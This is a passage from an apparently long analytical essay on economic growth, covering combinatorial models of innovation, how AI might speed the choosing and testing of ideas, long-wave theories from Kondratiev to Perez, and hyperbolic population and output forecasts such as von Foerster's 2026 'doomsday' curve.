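H is the number of untested combinations, R is total spending on research and development, and π is the chance that a combination succeeds, which rises with the money spent on it. The expected number of new ideas is H × π. When H is very large, each combination gets very little money, and π is roughly c × R/H, where c is a constant. The number of new ideas is then about c × R, so it is proportional to the budget and no longer depends on the number of combinations. If a society spends a constant share of its output on research, ideas and output eventually grow at the same constant exponential rate.

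Cheaper development raises the long-run growth rate, but growth accelerates only if the cost keeps falling. In a standard version of the model where capital earns a third of income, halving the cost of developing an idea would raise the long-run rate by about 59 percent. According to Clancy, Weitzman also considered cases where ideas become steadily easier to combine, which can produce a singularity, or steadily harder, which can bring growth to a halt. Tsur and Zemel add that an economy with too little capital stagnates however many combinations are available, because research is never worth its cost.

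### The adjacent possible and the Industrial Revolution

Weitzman's inventors choose what to combine and pay for each attempt. Kauffman and several co-authors removed both features and let new things arise by chance from whatever already exists. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman analysed a random version of this process in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019). *The TAP equation* (2022), named after the "theory of the adjacent possible", studies the average version:

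M(t+1) = (1 − μ) M(t) + Σ αᵢ C(M(t), i)

M(t) is the number of things that exist at step t, and μ is the share of them that disappears at each step. C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of M, and αᵢ is the chance that such a set yields something new. αᵢ falls as i rises, because larger sets are harder to fit together. The Σ adds up the results for sets of every size.

For example, suppose there are five things at the start and none ever disappears. At each step, every pair has a 1 in 100 chance of yielding something new, every set of three has a 1 in 1,000 chance, and so on. Single things yield nothing. The number of things after each step is an average, so it need not be whole.

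| Step | Number of things |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 9.6 |
| 25 | 13.2 |
| 30 | 24.8 |
| 31 | 32.0 |
| 32 | 48.9 |
| 33 | 149 |
| 34 | 1.4 million |
| 35 | a number with about 60,000 digits |

The stock does not double in the first twenty steps. The later explosion is much faster than growth in Weitzman's early rounds because the equation includes larger sets as well as pairs and lets the same set yield something new at every step.

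The number of things is still finite at each step, and a true singularity appears only in continuous time. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) shows this for a version of the model where sets of every size are equally likely to succeed. In that version, each extra thing at the start halves the time to the singularity, so ten extra things shorten it by a factor of about a thousand. The paper also cites work in which ageing effects prevent the singularity in some cases.

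The curve looks like the history of world output, which grew very slowly for most of two millennia and then shot up. Koppl, Devereaux, Herriot and Kauffman discuss this resemblance in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History* (2018). As Clancy describes their argument, people have always tinkered with the objects around them and kept whatever proved useful, and that alone would eventually turn slow growth into rapid growth, possibly without patents, a profit motive or any particular institutions. Koppl and colleagues argue that an industrial revolution was bound to happen somewhere at some time, but they don't claim to explain why it began in eighteenth-century Britain.

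The resemblance is weak evidence for this argument. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* mentions a rival explanation that doesn't involve combinations, in which the rate of invention was low and constant, then rose over a century or two as the world economy changed. This would produce the same curve. The equation also has many adjustable parameters, since each αᵢ can take its own value, and a long plateau followed by a steep rise has few features to match.

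*Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems* (2022) reports that the equation also roughly describes the growing complexity of molecules since the Big Bang, of living species over four billion years and of tools since *Australopithecus*, an early relative of modern humans. The paper treats this as a sign that the equation captures something fundamental. But a formula that roughly fits all three may fit almost anything that starts slowly and then speeds up. If so, its fit to economic history is weak evidence about what caused that history.

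The model has more trouble explaining what happened after the take-off. The number of things in the table rises from 49 to more than a million in two steps, whereas output per person has grown at a remarkably steady rate for about a century. To match that record, the model needs a brake like Weitzman's, and the brake would then determine the growth rate. The model also cannot date a future explosion, because the timing depends heavily on the starting number. Starting with ten things rather than five would make the blow-up in the table come about twenty steps sooner. The argument would be stronger if someone measured the chances of success independently and then used them to predict the date of the take-off.

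### Evolving circuits from one gate

A simulation can show how recombination works in a setting where the experimenter knows every part and every rule. In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, Arthur and Polak (2004) used logic circuits, which turn inputs of 0 and 1 into outputs of 0 and 1. They started with one component, the NAND gate, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. They also wrote a list of needs, such as comparing or adding two numbers.

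At each step, the program wired together up to twelve randomly chosen components and tested the resulting circuit against the list of needs. It kept the circuit if it came closer to meeting a need than any existing one, or did the same job with fewer parts. The new circuit then became a component for later circuits and replaced the inferior one wherever that one was in use.

The most complicated circuit to emerge was an 8-bit adder, which adds two eight-digit binary numbers. A circuit with that many inputs and outputs could behave in more than 10^177,554 different ways, so blind search would have practically no chance of finding the right one. When Arthur and Polak limited the list to needs useful for building adders, the program found the 8-bit adder within 64,000 steps. With the longer general list, some runs took more than 675,000 steps to find even a 4-bit adder.

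The program depended on intermediate needs. When Arthur and Polak removed the full adder, a small circuit that adds two digits and a carried digit, from the shorter list, the program didn't find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. It also did worse when they replaced the intermediate needs with random functions of the same size, and it often failed to reach complicated random goals. Recombination worked because adders have a regular structure and because the simpler circuits leading to them were already useful.

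Progress came in bursts. Soon after the program found a circuit for "or", for example, it found versions with three, four and five inputs. Better circuits also made older ones obsolete, and sometimes the older circuits' parts too. Most of these collapses were small and a few were large. Their frequency roughly followed a power law, falling as a fixed power of their size. Arthur and Polak compared the collapses to Schumpeter's "gales of destruction". They considered the power law only suggestive because the network was too small to show it over a wide range of sizes.

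The simulation shows that recombination can build complicated things from very simple ones, and that it can produce bursts without any outside shock. It is weaker evidence about the speed of invention. Arthur and Polak supplied the needs, whereas human inventors have to discover what people want. Their computer could also check each circuit exactly and with almost no effort, which is rarely possible with an engine or a drug.

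### Why better recipes become rare

Clancy's count and the circuit simulation both allow plenty of useful combinations if someone looks for them. In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) examines what happens when good combinations become rarer as technology improves. Jones treats each combination as a recipe with randomly drawn productivity, and assumes that producers use only the best recipe found so far. Most recipes are useless, such as "chicken ice cream", an example attributed to the economist George Akerlof.

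After K recipes have been tried, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is about 1/K, whatever the distribution of productivity. The distribution determines how much better a new record is. With an exponential distribution, where very good recipes are rare, the productivity of the best recipe grows only with the logarithm of K. If the average recipe has a productivity of 1, the best of a thousand recipes is typically about 7, the best of a million about 14 and the best of a trillion about 28.

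These totals are the numbers of recipes that ten, twenty and forty ingredients can make. Doubling the number of ingredients squares the number of recipes but only doubles the productivity of the best one. If the number of ingredients grows exponentially, productivity grows at the same rate, because the growing rarity of improvements offsets the rapid growth in combinations.

Jones shows that this balance depends on how rare very good recipes are. The table assumes that the number of ingredients always grows exponentially.

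| Distribution of productivity | Very good recipes | Growth of the best recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Gompertz | extremely rare | linear |
| Normal | rare | exponential, at half the rate of the ingredients |
| Exponential | rare | exponential, at the same rate as the ingredients |
| Lognormal | less rare | faster than exponential |
| Pareto | fairly common | explosive |

Nobody has measured the distribution of all possible technologies, and small differences in its upper end determine whether growth is linear or explosive. Jones prefers the exponential cases partly because they fit the steady growth of the past century and a rising flow of patents. Jones also assumes that recipes are independent draws, but recipes that share most of their ingredients probably perform similarly, a case he leaves to future research.

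The model also assumes that researchers can sort through a rapidly growing number of recipes. Jones argues that they can dismiss bad ones at a glance, as chess grandmasters ignore most possible moves, so only the promising ones take time. Clancy notes that if every recipe needed a costly test, research budgets could not keep up with the number of recipes and progress would slow. Steady growth in Jones's model therefore requires researchers' ability to choose well among combinations to keep pace with the number of combinations.

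### If choosing is the slow part

AI could help most with this kind of choice. In Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019), *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, a researcher has access to some of the world's ideas and searches among their combinations. If Z is the number of combinations, the researcher's discoveries are proportional to (Z^θ − 1)/θ, where θ measures how well the search works as Z grows. As θ approaches zero, this expression approaches the logarithm of Z, and the model becomes Jones's idea production function.

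Suppose a researcher's accessible knowledge doubles from twenty ideas to forty, which raises the number of possible combinations, Z, from about a million to about a trillion. The resulting increase in discoveries depends on θ. Discoveries double if θ is zero, rise fivefold if it is 0.1, and rise about a thousandfold if it is 0.5. If θ stays above zero forever, even by a tiny amount, the growth rate eventually rises without limit.

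In their main case, Agrawal and colleagues assume that better AI raises θ for a while, but that the number of combinations eventually overwhelms any search method and θ falls back towards zero. AI then speeds up growth temporarily without changing the long-run rate. They chose this assumption partly because unlimited growth would break any reasonable growth model, so the absence of an explosion is built into the model rather than a finding about AI.

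AI can also help researchers find existing knowledge, which raises the long-run growth rate even in the cautious case. If the research workforce grows by 1 percent a year and researchers don't duplicate each other's work, the growth rate is 1/(1 − φ) percent a year, where φ measures how well access to knowledge keeps up with its growth. Increasing φ from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the rate from 2 to 2.5 percent.

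Clancy defends the assumption that search must eventually fail by arguing that no computer could examine every possible combination. The US patent office sorts inventions into more than 150,000 detailed classes, and if each class counts as one component, there are about 10^45,181 combinations. But this number alone doesn't prove that search must fail. Human inventors can't examine every combination either, and Arthur and Polak's program found its 8-bit adder in a far larger space using random wiring and a list of useful intermediate goals. An AI system only needs to predict where good combinations are likely to be. Whether such predictions stay accurate as technology becomes more complicated probably depends on how regular the remaining possibilities are, which can't be determined by counting combinations.

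### If testing is the slow part

Good predictions also reduce the number of tests needed for each discovery. Suppose that one candidate drug in 100 works, so a laboratory needs 100 tests on average to find one. If an AI system picks candidates so well that one in ten works, the laboratory needs only ten tests on average and makes discoveries ten times as fast, even though each test takes as long as before. Better choices can speed up this laboratory at most a hundredfold, because it must still run one test to confirm even a perfect prediction. After that, only running tests faster or running more at once would help.

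Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2022), in *Superhuman Science*, found that better predictions can reduce or increase demand for testing, depending on the type of innovation. In a later model, *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* (2024), they concluded that the gains from AI may not materialise unless laboratories invest heavily in testing capacity.

Producing hypotheses faster helps research much less than producing better ones. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the geneticist Ran Blekhman considers a project in which reading the literature and forming hypotheses take 5 percent of the time. Doing both a hundred times faster would shorten the whole project by less than 5 percent. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, multiplies the productivity of four stages: asking questions, generating ideas, designing solutions and testing them. A tenfold improvement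 in ideas therefore raises output tenfold even if testing stays the same. Blekhman's calculation applies to AI that produces the same hypotheses sooner. If AI makes each test more likely to succeed, Oettl's formula is a better fit, at least until nearly all tests succeed.

The recombination account can therefore support an explosion or a modest speed-up, depending on the field. AI can choose and check the combinations if a computer can run the test, as with Arthur and Polak's circuits, but much of the work remains slow if the test needs cells, patients or a factory. Blekhman describes a start-up, Capable, whose laboratory goes from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Only one of the six parts of its platform involves AI; the others include rapid synthesis, quality control, and tests on cells and mice. Testing can evidently become much faster, though here that required a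 purpose-built laboratory.

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, expect AI to help scientists rather than replace them, with larger gains in data-rich biology than in parts of physics where unexplained results are scarce. They treat human judgement as indispensable for some tasks, especially where data are sparse, which is another assumption that more capable AI could undermine. Limits on physical testing would remain even then, and AI developers also take them seriously. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question that AI agents raise for science policy.

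AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins, offers some early evidence. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that scientists still determine structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before, using the predictions to help. Basic research on proteins that had no known structure before rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on proteins that did. They found no sign so far that early-stage drug developers are targeting the proteins that had no known structure, although they think this may change.

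## Theories of innovation waves

Recombination can produce bursts of invention, as it did in Arthur and Polak's circuits, but those bursts had no regular size or spacing. A theory of long waves has to explain why bursts large enough to change whole economies would come about half a century apart. Economists have attributed the waves to the slow build-up of capital, a shortage of bold entrepreneurs, the pressure of depressions and the slowness of institutions. Whether to expect AI to follow the pattern depends on which of these explanations is right.

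### Kondratiev's long cycles

Kondratiev collected 25 series on prices, wages, interest rates, trade, bank deposits and output for England, France, Germany, the United States and the world, running from about 1780 to the 1920s. As Hecht (2023) describes in *Are Long Waves 50 Years?*, he fitted a trend line to a series, took each year's deviation from the line, and replaced it with the average deviation over the nine years centred on that year. This removed most of the ordinary business cycle, which lasts about 7 to 11 years, and left a slower rise and fall of about 50 years. The data covered fewer than three of these longer cycles. Eugen Slutsky, who worked at Kondratiev's institute in Moscow, proved that averaging random numbers can itself create smooth cycles. However, Hecht also finds a cycle of about 50 years using a method that estimates trend and cycles together.

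In Hecht's account, Kondratiev thought that capital drove the waves by accumulating over decades and then running down. He saw new technologies, gold discoveries and wars as depending on that movement rather than causing it. The theory implied that capitalism would keep renewing itself, which contradicted Soviet doctrine. The authorities imprisoned Kondratiev in 1930 and executed him in 1938.

### Why innovations might cluster

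Schumpeter (1934) argues in *The Theory of Economic Development* that innovation causes economic booms. He starts from the claim that few people can do something nobody has done before. Once a pioneer succeeds, the obstacles shrink and less gifted people can follow. There are many more of them, so they arrive in growing numbers, first in the pioneer's industry and then in others, and their investment creates a boom.

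The boom then causes its own end. The new entrepreneurs borrow money to buy materials and equipment, which raises costs for established firms. After a few years, their products reach the market at about the same time and prices fall. They also repay their loans, which reduces credit in the economy. Nobody replaces them as borrowers, because competition has eliminated the profits in the new industry and the upheaval has made it hard to plan other new ventures. Schumpeter saw the depression that follows as the time the rest of the economy needs to adjust.

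In *Business Cycles* (1939), Schumpeter attributed cycles of about 40 months, nine years and half a century to innovation, with larger innovations producing longer cycles. He dated the long waves to 1787–1842 (cotton, iron and steam), 1842–1897 (railways) and 1897 onwards (electricity and cars).

Kuznets (1940), in *Schumpeter's Business Cycles*, asked why the pioneers should ever pause. If more innovations are always possible, a pioneer can move to another industry as soon as imitators take over the first one, and innovation will flow steadily. A shortage of talent makes pioneering rare but not periodic. Kuznets thought Schumpeter's theory needed inventions to come in bunches, as they did with textiles, iron and steam in the late eighteenth century and railways in the 1830s. But then the bunching itself needs an explanation. The arrival of a missing component that many inventions need could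 explain one bunch, but not why the next would come 50 years later.

Schumpeter also expected cycles to become milder as innovation turned into "a mere matter of calculation" and required less leadership. In a text completed in 1926, three years before the Great Depression began, he wrote that the record already seemed to confirm this. By the same reasoning, if AI systems could do the pioneering and companies could copy those systems at will, the scarcity of pioneers behind Schumpeter's clusters of innovation would largely disappear. Innovation might then become steadier, and possibly much faster.

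In 1975 the economist Gerhard Mensch argued that basic innovations cluster in depressions. He dated each innovation by its first successful sale, which can come decades after the invention. In his account, investors have little reason to risk money on untried products while established industries are profitable, but the risk becomes worth taking once those markets are saturated and profits fall. Perez and Murray Leach (2022), in *Technological Revolutions*, link the interest in Mensch's work to the high unemployment and inflation of the period. Economists have since disputed his counts. Generative AI fits the argument badly, since some of the world's most profitable companies paid for much of its development.

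### From output cycles to structural change

Christopher Freeman, a British economist of innovation, thought that the date of an innovation mattered less than its spread. Louçã (2019), in *As Time Went By*, illustrates this with electricity, distinguishing the technology itself from its spread through Thomas Edison's corporation or the power lines of the New Deal. Freeman attributed long periods of poor growth to a mismatch between a new set of technologies and laws, skills and management practices that still suit the old one.

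Perez, who worked with Freeman from the 1980s, went further and stopped looking for the waves in total output. Perez and Murray Leach argue that such totals hide more than they reveal. This change frees the theory from a century of arguments about statistics but makes it harder to test, because steady growth in output no longer counts against it and much of the evidence is historians' judgements about when one era ended and another began.

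Perez defines a technological revolution as a cluster of technologies that depend on one another. It normally includes a cheap input that almost every industry uses, a new infrastructure and a new common sense about how to organise production. In the age of mass production, these were oil, road networks and the assembly line.

Each revolution spreads in two phases. During installation, financiers fund experiments, new industries destroy old ones, inequality grows and a bubble forms. The bubble's collapse leads to a turning point, a recession in which political pressure for reform builds. If governments respond well, deployment follows. Producers replace financiers in the lead, the technologies spread through the whole economy, and more people share in the gains. Perez calls the best of these years golden ages.

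| Start | Revolution | Bubble | Turning point | Years from start to turning point | Golden age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1771 | Factories, canals and water power | Canal mania | 1797–1801 | 26 | British growth of the early 1800s |
| 1829 | Steam and railways | Railway mania | 1848–50 | 19 | Victorian boom |
| 1875 | Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | Infrastructure abroad, funded from London | 1890–95 | 15 | Belle Époque and Progressive Era |
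| 1908 | Oil, cars and mass production | The 1920s boom | 1929–33 (Europe), 1929–43 (US) | 21 | Post-war boom |
| 1971 | Computing and telecommunications | Internet shares, then housing and finance | 2000–03, then 2008 with no end date | 29 | None yet |

Deployment can take very different forms. Perez and Murray Leach point out that Stalin, Hitler and the Western democracies all used the technologies of mass production.

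Earlier turning points lasted between 2 and 14 years, but the current revolution's has lasted more than 20 if it began in 2000. Wladawsky-Berger, who first met Perez in 2005 and has repeatedly asked her when deployment would start, reported in December 2025 that she had always answered that the financial correction had not yet gone far enough. In *Articles and Blogs*, Perez mainly blames the delay on the rise of China and a global financial system that has become detached from production. Perez and Louçã were both among Freeman's closest collaborators, but they disagree about which wave this is. Louçã, who wrote a book on long waves with Freeman, thinks the world is still in the fourth wave's downswing, which began in 1973–75.

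### General-purpose technologies and the early dip

In *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* (1995), Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg formally modelled technologies such as the steam engine and the semiconductor. A general-purpose technology is used across the economy, keeps improving and makes innovation more worthwhile in the industries that use it. Better chips encourage firms to write more software, and more software increases the reward for making better chips. But neither chip makers nor software firms receive all the benefits their work brings to the other, so both invest too little, and each waits for the other. A very useful technology can therefore spread slowly even if every firm acts sensibly.

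Elhanan Helpman and Trajtenberg turned this into a cycle in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap* (1998). A new technology is useless until firms have developed enough components that work with it. In a simple case of their model, output is:

Y = λ × n × X

X is the number of workers in production, n is the number of components available for the technology in use, and λ is that technology's quality. Suppose 100 workers use an old technology that has 100 components and a quality of 1. A new technology has a quality of 2 but no components. If 20 workers leave production to develop five components a year for it, the economy goes through the following stages.

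| Year | Components for the new technology | Technology in use | Output (before the change = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Old | 80 |
| 10 | 50 | Both equally good | 80 |
| 15 | 75 | New | 120 |
| 20, when developers return to production | 100 | New | 200 |

Output falls by a fifth for ten years and then doubles, so weak productivity figures soon after a technology arrives are poor evidence that it will fail. They are no evidence that it will succeed either, because a technology that never becomes useful would look the same at first.

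The model explains why a wave might start with a dip, but Helpman and Trajtenberg assume that new technologies arrive at regular intervals. The length of the dip depends on how much work the components need. If AI made developers ten times as productive, they would need one year rather than ten to produce the first 50 components. When the new technology is AI, some of this work is writing software, which AI can speed up directly. Retraining staff, changing the law and building power stations are harder to speed up.

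### Waves that get shorter

Some theorists combine waves with acceleration. The Slovak scholar Daniel Šmihula dated waves of innovation to 1600–1780, 1780–1880, 1880–1940, 1940–1985 and 1985–2015, which makes them 180, 100, 60, 45 and 30 years long. If each later wave lasted two-thirds as long as the one before, the next would take 20 years, and all the waves after 2015 would fit into 60 years, so the series would reach a finite-time singularity in 2075. The gaps between the starts of Perez's five revolutions are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years, so her chronology does not seem to show the same shortening.

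The Russian scholars Leonid Grinin and Andrey Korotayev work on a much longer scale. Grinin (2019), in *Kondratieff Waves, Technological Modes*, treats long waves as parts of far longer technological cycles. *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* divides the past 40,000 years into four of these, based on hunting and gathering, farming and crafts, industry and trade, and science and computing. Revolutions in farming, industry and computing begin the last three. Each cycle has six phases of roughly fixed proportions, with the first taking up 28 to 33 percent of the total. The rate of technological change is the number of transitions between phases per unit of time, and it closely follows a hyperbola:

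rate = C/(t₀ − t)

Here t is the date, C is a constant and t₀ is the singularity. The fit explains 99 percent of the variation.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds. Suppose a historian lists milestones 16,000, 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years before some date. Each interval is half as long as the last, so the rate of milestones doubles whenever the remaining time halves, which makes it a hyperbola. A list that becomes more detailed towards the present will therefore fit a hyperbola very well, and its singularity will fall close to the present. Technology may have sped up in this way, but the pattern could also arise because people remember more about recent centuries than about the Ice Age.

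The date of the singularity, t₀, also depends heavily on the theory. It is 2018 when calculated only from the phases observed so far, but moves to the early twenty-second century when *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* adds phases forecast from the fixed proportions. According to the paper, the hyperbolic pattern will have ended by then. It predicts an acceleration from the 2030s, driven by demand for medical technology in ageing societies, and a slowdown towards the end of the twenty-first century as older populations become more resistant to change.

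### Is AI a new revolution or part of the computing one?

Perez (2024), in *What Is AI's Place in History?*, argues that AI is a revolutionary technology within the technological revolution that began in 1971, rather than a new revolution, because it depends on the internet, which depends on microprocessors. Perez compares it to plastics, which transformed industries from textiles to construction but belonged to the age of mass production. Electricity similarly needed cheap steel for its equipment and cables, and became part of the age of steel and heavy engineering.

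AI's dependence on earlier technology doesn't settle whether it belongs to the current revolution or starts a new one, because every revolution in Perez's list grew out of the one before. Cheap steel first appeared during the age of railways and then became the basis of the next revolution. Observers in 1865 would have had trouble telling whether it was a late branch of the railway age or the start of something new. Early computers likewise appeared in the age of mass production. Perez accepts that AI could be a forerunner of this kind, leading to a sixth revolution centred on fields such as biotechnology and nanotechnology.

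Others think that the next wave may already be starting. American Affairs describes the wave of computing and early biotechnology as exhausted and looks for technologies that could replace it. According to Battelle Media's *Is AI the "Big Bang" or Merely a "Turning Point"?* (2025), many people in the industry had assumed that the internet was already well into deployment, which would make AI the natural candidate for the next revolution. The article suggests that generative AI may instead be just another step in deploying the internet. AI is also not the only candidate, since the political economist John Mathews identifies renewable energy as the sixth wave.

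Calling AI a new revolution makes it sound more important, but puts its widest effects further away than treating it as part of the computing revolution. If a sixth revolution began with the release of ChatGPT in 2022, and its installation takes 15 to 29 years like the earlier ones, the turning point would come between 2037 and 2051, with broad use only after that. If AI belongs to the computing revolution, much of the infrastructure already exists, and broad use could begin as soon as governments carry out the necessary reforms. In that case, a sixth revolution might start around the middle of the century, after 20 or 30 years of deployment, although revolutions can overlap.

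A crash in AI investment would fit both readings, since it could be the overdue correction that Perez expects or the end of a new revolution's first bubble. It also would not show that AI was a disappointment, because the Victorian boom came after the railway mania.

### What five cases can show

Only four of Perez's revolutions have run their course. If all four count as successes, Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for small samples, gives a five-in-six chance that the next one will follow the same pattern. That leaves a one-in-six chance of something else, which is far too high to dismiss an intelligence explosion. The estimate also favors the pattern, because the formula assumes that the cases are a fair test of it, but scholars identified the pattern by studying these same cases and dated most of them long after the event. Perez has been able to follow the computing revolution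 as it happened, and it has not had the golden age that the pattern includes.

The dates also do little to narrow a forecast. With gaps of 33 to 63 years between revolutions, a sixth could start at any time from 2004 to 2034. Other scholars divide the same history differently. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee count two machine ages, and Klaus Schwab counts four industrial revolutions. Perez and Murray Leach had hoped to compare the data behind such schemes but found the data too scarce and disputed. They conclude that nobody can judge the schemes correct or incorrect, because each answers a different question. This is a reasonable defence of a scheme for organising history, but it makes the scheme a poor basis for a confident forecast.

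The most important difference is that no earlier technology could do research on itself. Steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, and computers help engineers design better chips, but people have still done most of the inventing. No technology replaced the researchers in past waves, so we can't learn from them whether r, the returns to research effort, would be above 1 if one did. If AI could take over the work of pioneers and of the people who develop complementary inventions, it would also weaken two of the proposed causes of the waves.

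Wave theorists can reply that research was never the only slow part. However quickly AI improves, hospitals still have to change how they work, courts have to decide who is liable for mistakes, and voters may resist losing their jobs. This is a strong argument about economic output, and Freeman's mismatch describes these delays well. It doesn't rule out faster adoption than in the past, because AI reaches most firms through computers and networks they already have. The argument is weaker for AI capability, since a laboratory can use its own systems for research long before hospitals and courts adapt.

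A financial crash could slow gains in capability as well, because laboratories need investors to pay for chips. In the growth models described earlier, if a crash stopped new purchases, the stock of chips would stay fixed, and fully automated software research could then keep accelerating only if r were above 1.

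## Long-run records of population and output

Growth rates should have risen over history if technology speeds itself up, and should also have risen and fallen at fairly regular intervals if it comes in waves. Economists have usable figures for world output from about 1870. For earlier times they depend mostly on population estimates, which get rougher the further back they go. Forecasters have nevertheless used these records to predict when growth would explode, and one forecast gave an exact day.

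### The hyperbola that ended in 2026

In *Doomsday* (1960), the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and the 1950s:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

In this equation, N is the number of people and t is the date. The population becomes infinite in mid-November 2026, and because the exponent is almost exactly 1, it doubles whenever the time left until then halves. The population estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7 percent. Von Foerster and colleagues explained the curve's shape by cooperation. Crowding slows the growth of fruit flies in a milk bottle because they compete for food, but people can communicate and join forces against nature, so a larger population might grow faster.

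The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke. The fitted date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster expected some kind of control to stop the growth well before then.

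The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates of what happened.

| Start of year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The population stayed ahead of the formula for three decades and fell behind it only in the mid-1990s. A 1987 follow-up in *Science*, which Umpleby lists among the responses to the paper, was titled "Still Ahead of Schedule". The slowdown was visible earlier in growth rates. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that population growth peaked in the 1960s, just after the paper appeared. By 1990 the formula required growth of 2.7 percent a year, but the actual rate was about 1.8 percent.

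Population stopped following the curve because people had fewer children. The global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. *Terra Incognita* (Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026) estimates that humanity is now likely below replacement fertility for the first time, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). Of the 236 countries studied, 219 have a country-specific downward trend, and none of these trends is levelling off. Von Foerster and colleagues had called for a control mechanism to hold families to just over two children. The world has reached about that number, mostly through parents' own choices.

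A curve that fit two thousand years of data well gave useful forecasts for about thirty years and absurd ones after that. The earlier data could not have shown when better technology would stop leading to larger families. The predicted date of the singularity was also less certain than its margin of error implies. The physics blog post *End of the world in 2026?* reports that a curve with its singularity around 2100 and an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well.

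### Kremer's two tests

In Kremer's model, more people have more ideas and ideas support more people, so the model predicts that the population growth rate is proportional to population. Kremer tested this on population estimates going back to one million BC. In the best-fitting line, annual growth rises by about 0.52 percentage points for every billion people, and the line accounts for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates.

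That high figure comes mainly from the last few centuries, when growth rates were large enough to dominate the statistics. The table uses population estimates from Kremer's paper. Its last column gives the growth the line implies for the population at the start and end of each period.

| Period | Population (millions) | Average growth a year | Growth implied by Kremer's line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000–10,000 BC | 0.125 to 4 | 0.0004% | 0.0001–0.002% |
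| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 to 5 | 0.004% | 0.002–0.003% |
| 5000–1000 BC | 5 to 50 | 0.06% | 0.003–0.03% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 to 170 | 0.12% | 0.03–0.09% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% | 0.09–0.14% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 425 | 0.09% | 0.14–0.22% |
| 1500–1750 | 425 to 720 | 0.21% | 0.22–0.38% |
| 1750–1950 | 720 to 2,516 | 0.63% | 0.38–1.3% |
| 1950–1990 | 2,516 to 5,333 | 1.9% | 1.3–2.8% |

Growth was much faster in the last row than in the first, but it did not speed up steadily. It was faster than the line implies from about 10,000 BC to AD 1, then slower until about 1750. Between 1000 BC and AD 1500 the population grew more than eightfold, but its growth rate showed no upward trend.

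Kremer's other test, which doesn't use growth rates, compares five regions that rising seas cut off from one another at the end of the last Ice Age, around 10,000 BC. The regions are Eurasia with Africa, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania, and Flinders Island, which lies between Tasmania and the mainland. All five started with similar hunting technology. If more people produce more ideas, the regions with room for more people should have advanced further by the time European ships reconnected them.

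Around 1500, the more densely populated regions generally had more advanced technology. Eurasia and Africa had about 4.9 people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4, and Australia and Tasmania about 0.03 each. The people of Flinders Island had died out. The Americas had farming and cities but did not make iron tools, Australians lived by hunting and gathering, and Tasmanians had simpler tools than mainland Australians.

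The ranking holds even with large errors in the data. Kremer put the population of the Americas at 14 million. *Earth System Impacts of the European Arrival and Great Dying in the Americas After 1492* (Koch et al., 2019) estimates about 60 million, which would raise the density to 1.6 people per square kilometre and leave the order unchanged. But there are only five regions, and they differed in more than size. Eurasia had more plants and animals suitable for farming, for example, and much of Australia is desert. The comparison also can't distinguish hyperbolic growth from weaker kinds of feedback, because any model in which more people invent more things predicts the same ranking.

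### Sudden jumps or a smooth curve

Hanson modeled a similar record, two million years of estimated world output, as three exponential growth modes with a jump in the growth rate between each. He extrapolated a fourth mode from the size of the past jumps.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed relative to the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
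| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |
| Next mode, if the pattern continues | 9 to 16 days | 144 to 246 times |

If the calculation starts from the 15 years that world output actually takes to double, the next doubling time becomes three to five weeks. Each earlier mode multiplied world output by a few hundred, or about eight doublings, before the next one took over. Eight doublings at industrial speeds take between 50 and 120 years, so Hanson estimated that a new mode could appear within a century. Hanson wrote that the record "weakly suggests" this, which seems right for a pattern with two jumps. The fit also suggested that the transition to industry was smoother than the transition to farming, because industry grew alongside farming and depended on it, whereas farming replaced hunting.

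Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, returned to the smooth curve and added chance. Von Foerster's method treats each departure from the curve as an isolated error. In a real economy a shock has lasting effects. A plague that kills a third of the population also removes a third of the inventors, so growth stays slower for generations. Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, built this into a model of world output Y from 10,000 BC to 2019. Without its random part, it reads:

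growth rate of Y = sY^B + δ

Here s, B and δ are constants estimated from the data. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If s and B are positive, larger economies grow faster and output can reach infinity at a finite date. Random shocks push the economy up or down at every moment, so the model gives a range of dates for this, with a median of 2047.

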